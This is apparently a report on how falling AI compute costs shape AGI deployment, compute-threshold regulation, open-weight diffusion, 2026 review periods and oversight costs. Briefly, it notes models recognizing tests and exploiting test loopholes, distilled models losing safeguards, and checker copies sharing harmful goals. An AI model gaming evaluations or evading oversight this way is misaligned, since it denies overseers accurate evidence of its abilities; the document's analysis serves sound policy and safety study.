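Each halving of cost also doubles the number of copies that the same chips can run. Karpathy's cheap copy of GPT-2 cost about $3 an hour for each H100 chip, so $1,000 buys an hour on about 330 of them. A developer with 100,000 such chips could therefore run enough AGI to do the work of about 300 people. One year later, the same chips could do the work of this many:

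| Past rate | After a year at the past rate | After a year at eight times the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1,000 | 4.2 million |
| Linear programming | 500 | 17,000 |
| Chess | 360 | 1,400 |

The last column is too optimistic for an AGI this expensive. Forethought's eightfold speedup assumes a 900-fold increase in research labor. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers would need the equivalent of 900,000, but the laboratory considered here has only enough chips for the equivalent of 300.

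In Forethought's model, the pace of research rises with the 0.3 power of labor, so going from 1,000 researchers to 1,300 makes research only 8% faster. When the AGI's cost has fallen tenfold, the laboratory has the equivalent of 4,000 researchers and research is about 50% faster. Over the whole fall in cost, these speedups bring the AGI to $100 an hour about a fifth sooner than the past rate would, or after 1.6 years instead of 1.9 at the language model rate. Even that assumes every chip does research work and none is needed for experiments. If the first AGI is expensive, the faster research that is supposed to lower its cost would therefore come later.

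The first AGI could also be cheap to run. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If one copy ran on eight chips and worked at a person's speed, it would cost about $24 an hour, less than the person in the example. If the model had been trained on 100,000 chips, those chips could run 12,500 copies on the first day.

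Besides running more copies, developers can use efficiency gains to run each copy faster or, as KataGo's developers did, to train a stronger system.

### Could the first AGI be too expensive to use?

In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that the most capable agents are becoming more expensive. He looked at what a model costs per hour of human work at its time horizon, which is METR's measure of the longest task the model completes half the time. If a model's time horizon is two hours and each task of that length costs $20, its hourly cost is $10.

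METR had published a chart showing how each model's horizon grows with spending. At first, extra spending raises the horizon more than proportionally, so the hourly cost falls. Then returns diminish and the horizon levels off. On each curve, Ord marked a "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest, and a saturation point, where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

At the sweet spot, Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour and o3 cost $40, while a human engineer cost $120. Hourly costs were far higher near a model's limit. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour at the start of its plateau. GPT-5 cost about $13 on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 at its full horizon of an hour and a half. These are the costs of attempting tasks, and about half the attempts fail.

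The models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord concluded, on what he called moderate evidence, that the cost of the best performance is probably rising and that practical use will lag further and further behind METR's trend. The chart covered only a few models, and its prices for o3 and GPT-5 were estimates based on an older, more expensive model, so the true costs of those two could be several times lower.

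Critics also object to the method. The spending needed to reach a model's plateau must cover its most expensive successes, which are often on tasks much longer than its horizon. Dividing that budget by the shorter horizon overstates the hourly cost. When the critics counted only spending on completed tasks near each model's horizon, they found a cost of about 3% of a person's, with no upward trend. Their figure may be too low, because models probably succeed more often on tasks that are cheap for their length.

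A similar argument arose over the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will be able to do all of a laboratory's coding, a milestone called the Automated Coder. One commenter cited Ord and imagined an Automated Coder that arrives in 2031 but is too expensive to use until 2035. The forecasters replied that their milestone already includes a limit on cost, so in this scenario the Automated Coder would arrive in 2035, and 2031 would bring only a very expensive imitation.

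The group's earlier forecast, AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, set such a limit. It defined a "superhuman coder" as a system that a company could run on 5% of its computing, with 30 agents for every human research engineer, each finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. An AGI that needs 330 chips to replace one person would fall far short of this definition.

The two sides partly disagree about what to count as the arrival date. In the example, AGI arrives on the first day if only ability counts, and between 2 and 12 years later if it must also cost no more than a person. Unlike Ord, the forecasters also think that extra spending can't make up for a weaker model on long tasks, since GPT-4o levels off at about ten minutes however much is spent on it, and that an ability that is expensive at first reliably gets cheap soon afterward. The record since o3 supports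 the second claim.

A company might pay $1,000 an hour for an AGI to do work that is urgent or that no employee can do. The period when AGI is this expensive could be valuable for oversight, because only a few copies would exist and only rich organizations could run them.

### How training thresholds wear away

Some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing. Regulators can estimate how much computing a model will use before anyone trains it, but nobody can predict exactly what it will be able to do. These rules become weaker over time because the amount of computing needed for a given ability keeps falling.

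Barnett, who works at MIRI, analyzes a proposed international agreement that relies on such a compute threshold to halt dangerous AI development. The agreement would require states to ban training runs above the threshold, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, and track new chips from the factory. A law that uses a compute threshold to decide which developers must report their models has the same weakness.

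Barnett cites estimates that the training compute needed for a fixed ability falls between 3 and 60 times a year. The low figure matches the statistical study of language models, while the high one is six times Epoch AI's best guess of 10. The table shows what these rates mean for a dangerous model whose first training run uses ten times as much computing as the threshold allows, on 100,000 chips:

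| Yearly reduction in training compute | Time until the model fits under the threshold (10 times less) | Time until 100 chips are enough (1,000 times less) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 3 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 1.7 years |

The two columns show separate problems. Once the model falls below the threshold, a monitored data center can legally train it, so governments have to lower the threshold. Lowering it no longer helps once 100 chips are enough, because somebody could train the model on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. Barnett says that regulating AI through computing would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough.

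Lowering a threshold also brings in more models that are not dangerous, and their number is already growing because training budgets are growing. Epoch AI projects that tens to hundreds of models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030. A threshold fixed at that level would cover many ordinary models and could still miss a dangerous one trained with newer methods.

Running a model for longer can also make up for less training. A model trained below the threshold might become dangerous if its user spends enough on reasoning, as o3's 1,024 attempts per puzzle suggest. Barnett notes that if this reasoning takes a lot of computing, it may be possible only in large data centers that inspectors already watch. But falling inference costs would reduce that protection too.

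The agreement would also restrict research that improves efficiency, and Barnett thinks a halt needs some restriction of this kind to last more than a few months. He suggests tracking the researchers and interviewing them regularly, because few people can advance the frontier. Monitoring researchers stops working if AI systems can do the research. A single copied model could then lower the compute needed for training, using only the chips needed to run the model.

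Barnett rates progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse. Governments can in principle find and collect smuggled chips, but they can't make people forget a published method. Deleting a dangerous model would not solve the problem either, because the best open models take up about a terabyte and nobody can prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. Barnett therefore recommends preventing such a model from being trained. His employer has long favored halting the development of advanced AI, but the threshold calculations don't depend on that view.

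### Who else could build or run it

Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and five companies can afford it. If better algorithms cut the cost tenfold, many more organizations can afford the run at $100 million. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown call this the access effect. The five companies can use the same algorithms, so their $1 billion now buys ten times as much effective training, which the researchers call the performance effect. The leaders may therefore keep their advantage even as other organizations gain abilities that only the leaders had.

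Whether the leaders' advantage protects anyone depends on the danger. Being ahead helps in a contest, such as attacking and defending computer networks. But if a model can teach someone to build a biological weapon, the number of people with access to it matters, however much better the leading model is.

Access to the capabilities of current models spreads within months. Epoch AI has measured several of these lags, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of the lag for cyberattack and cyberdefense skills. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model.

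| Models that trail | Models they are compared with | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, general ability, since January 2026 | Best closed models | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight model, cyber skills, October 2026 | Best closed models | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight models, cyber skills, August 2026 | Best closed models | 4 to 7 months | Semafor |
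| Best Chinese models, since 2023 | Best US models | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Models that run on one gaming graphics card, 2025 | Best models of any size | 6 to 12 months | Epoch AI |

The last row is the most relevant to efficiency, because it limits the hardware to a single card that cost under $2,500. Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be longer, since developers often tune small models to the benchmarks.

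Besides efficiency, these lags depend on how much competitors spend, what leading companies publish, and how easily others can train their models on answers from the leaders' models. A lag could grow if the leaders made such copying harder.

The first AGI might take much longer to reach home computers than today's models do. In the example, it needs 330 H100s to replace one person. Cutting that to one H100 takes over eight halvings, or about five years at the language model rate, and a gaming card has less memory than an H100. A smaller machine could still run the AGI more slowly, as long as the model fit in its memory. A single H100 would take about two weeks to do an hour of a person's work.

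### Review periods in 2026

Developers and governments now set aside some time to check new models. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, as Lawfare described in October. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

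In November, Anthropic announced two further steps in an essay by its chief executive, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which argues for slowing down without stopping. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making AI more capable. The company has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei calls this a very substantial delay because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on post-training anyway.

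Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated how much these steps would delay two milestones. One is an AI as good as the best human AI researchers. The other is an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work, which is close to AGI as defined here. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median delays:

| Step | Delay to the AI researcher | Delay to white-collar automation |
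|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei proposes as law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures for the longer wait are based on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI model. The six-week training delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates this. All these estimates are very uncertain. Lifland would prefer an immediate pause in AI research and an international agreement to slow it down.

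A six-week delay sets progress back by only a few days because research continues in the meantime. If the compute needed for training halves every four to eight months, six weeks of research cuts it by 11% to 21%. A run planned to take 100 days could then take 11 to 21 fewer days. The idle chips can also run experiments, which probably make up much of the remaining time.

The 14-day wait stops only the newest model from doing research. Older models and staff keep working, so research slows but does not stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the wait far too short. If six more generations of Claude were enough to reach dangerous levels once AI improves itself, as Häggström supposes, the waits would total 84 days.

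The AGI in the example would cost $1,000 an hour at the start of each period. Its cost at the end depends on how fast research goes:

| Period | Cost at the end, at the language model rate | Cost at the end, at eight times that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $955 | $690 |
| 30 days | $905 | $455 |
| 6 weeks | $870 | $335 |
| 90 days | $745 | $95 |

At the past rate, the cost of an AGI would barely change during a 30-day review, so an initial estimate of how many copies will exist would still be roughly right. At eight times that rate, the number of copies could double in 30 days, and the AGI's cost would fall to the person's wage within 90 days. The eightfold rate needs far more research labor than this AGI could supply at first, so it would more likely apply to a later, cheaper system.

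The shortest lag in the previous table, four months, is longer than any of these periods. A company that waited 30 days would still be ahead of the average open-weight model, but perhaps not ahead of its closest rival.

### Reviewing a model that gets cheaper

A review usually covers one model at one level of spending. Cottier's *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* notes that evaluating the best models is getting more expensive while access to a given ability is getting cheaper. Reasoning models do better when users spend more, so a tester on a small budget may miss abilities that a user with a larger one would find.

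Testing the AGI in the example on 1,000 tasks that take a person eight hours each would cost $8 million. Waiting until the price fell to $100 an hour would reduce this to $800,000, but by then many more people could use the AGI. Spending more on early tests can therefore show what an AI can do before it is widely available. o3's expensive ARC-AGI run gave such a preview a year before GPT-5.2 Pro beat its score at a far lower cost.

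More money does not solve every problem with testing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more often recognize when someone is testing them and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

A cheaper version may also need its own review. Much of the fall in inference cost comes from distillation, in which a smaller model is trained to imitate a larger one. The smaller model may learn the original's skills without all of its safeguards, so a safety test of the original is weak evidence that the smaller one will refuse a dangerous request. If a series of smaller models halves the cost of matching the first AGI every seven months, a regulator would have to review several models for that AGI alone.

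### Cheaper AI for defenders and overseers

Cheaper AI also helps the people who guard against misuse. Amodei argues that well-directed AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. A hospital that could not afford an AGI security expert at $1,000 an hour might use one at $10 an hour.

But costs fall for attackers too. Defenders with ten times the attackers' budget can run ten times as many copies of a model at any price, so the balance doesn't change. Defenders gain if they get access first. With open-weight models four to seven months behind in cyber skills, a developer could give software companies early use of a new model to find and fix weaknesses before a comparable open-weight model appears. Once it does, users can remove its guardrails, as Semafor notes.

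As AI gets cheaper, human supervision becomes relatively more expensive, which gives overseers a stronger reason to want cheap AI for checking. If a person earning $100 an hour checks one hour in every ten of an AGI's work, the checking costs $10 per AGI-hour. That adds 1% to the cost of an AGI at $1,000 an hour and 10% at $100. At $10 an hour, checking doubles the cost, and companies will be tempted to do less of it. If a second AGI with the same hourly price does the checking instead, it adds 10% whatever that price is.

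A copy of a model that checks the model's work could share its mistakes or harmful goals. An overseer could instead use an older model that people trust more, but that model might not be able to assess the work. Both problems matter less for work that is easy to check, such as SAT solving, than for a business plan or a medical study.

The case for defense is weakest for harms that need only one copy of a model. If one copy can help a small group design a dangerous virus, a million defensive copies might speed up a vaccine but would not cancel out the danger. For such harms, it matters more how long the first AGI stays expensive and who has access to it in the meantime.
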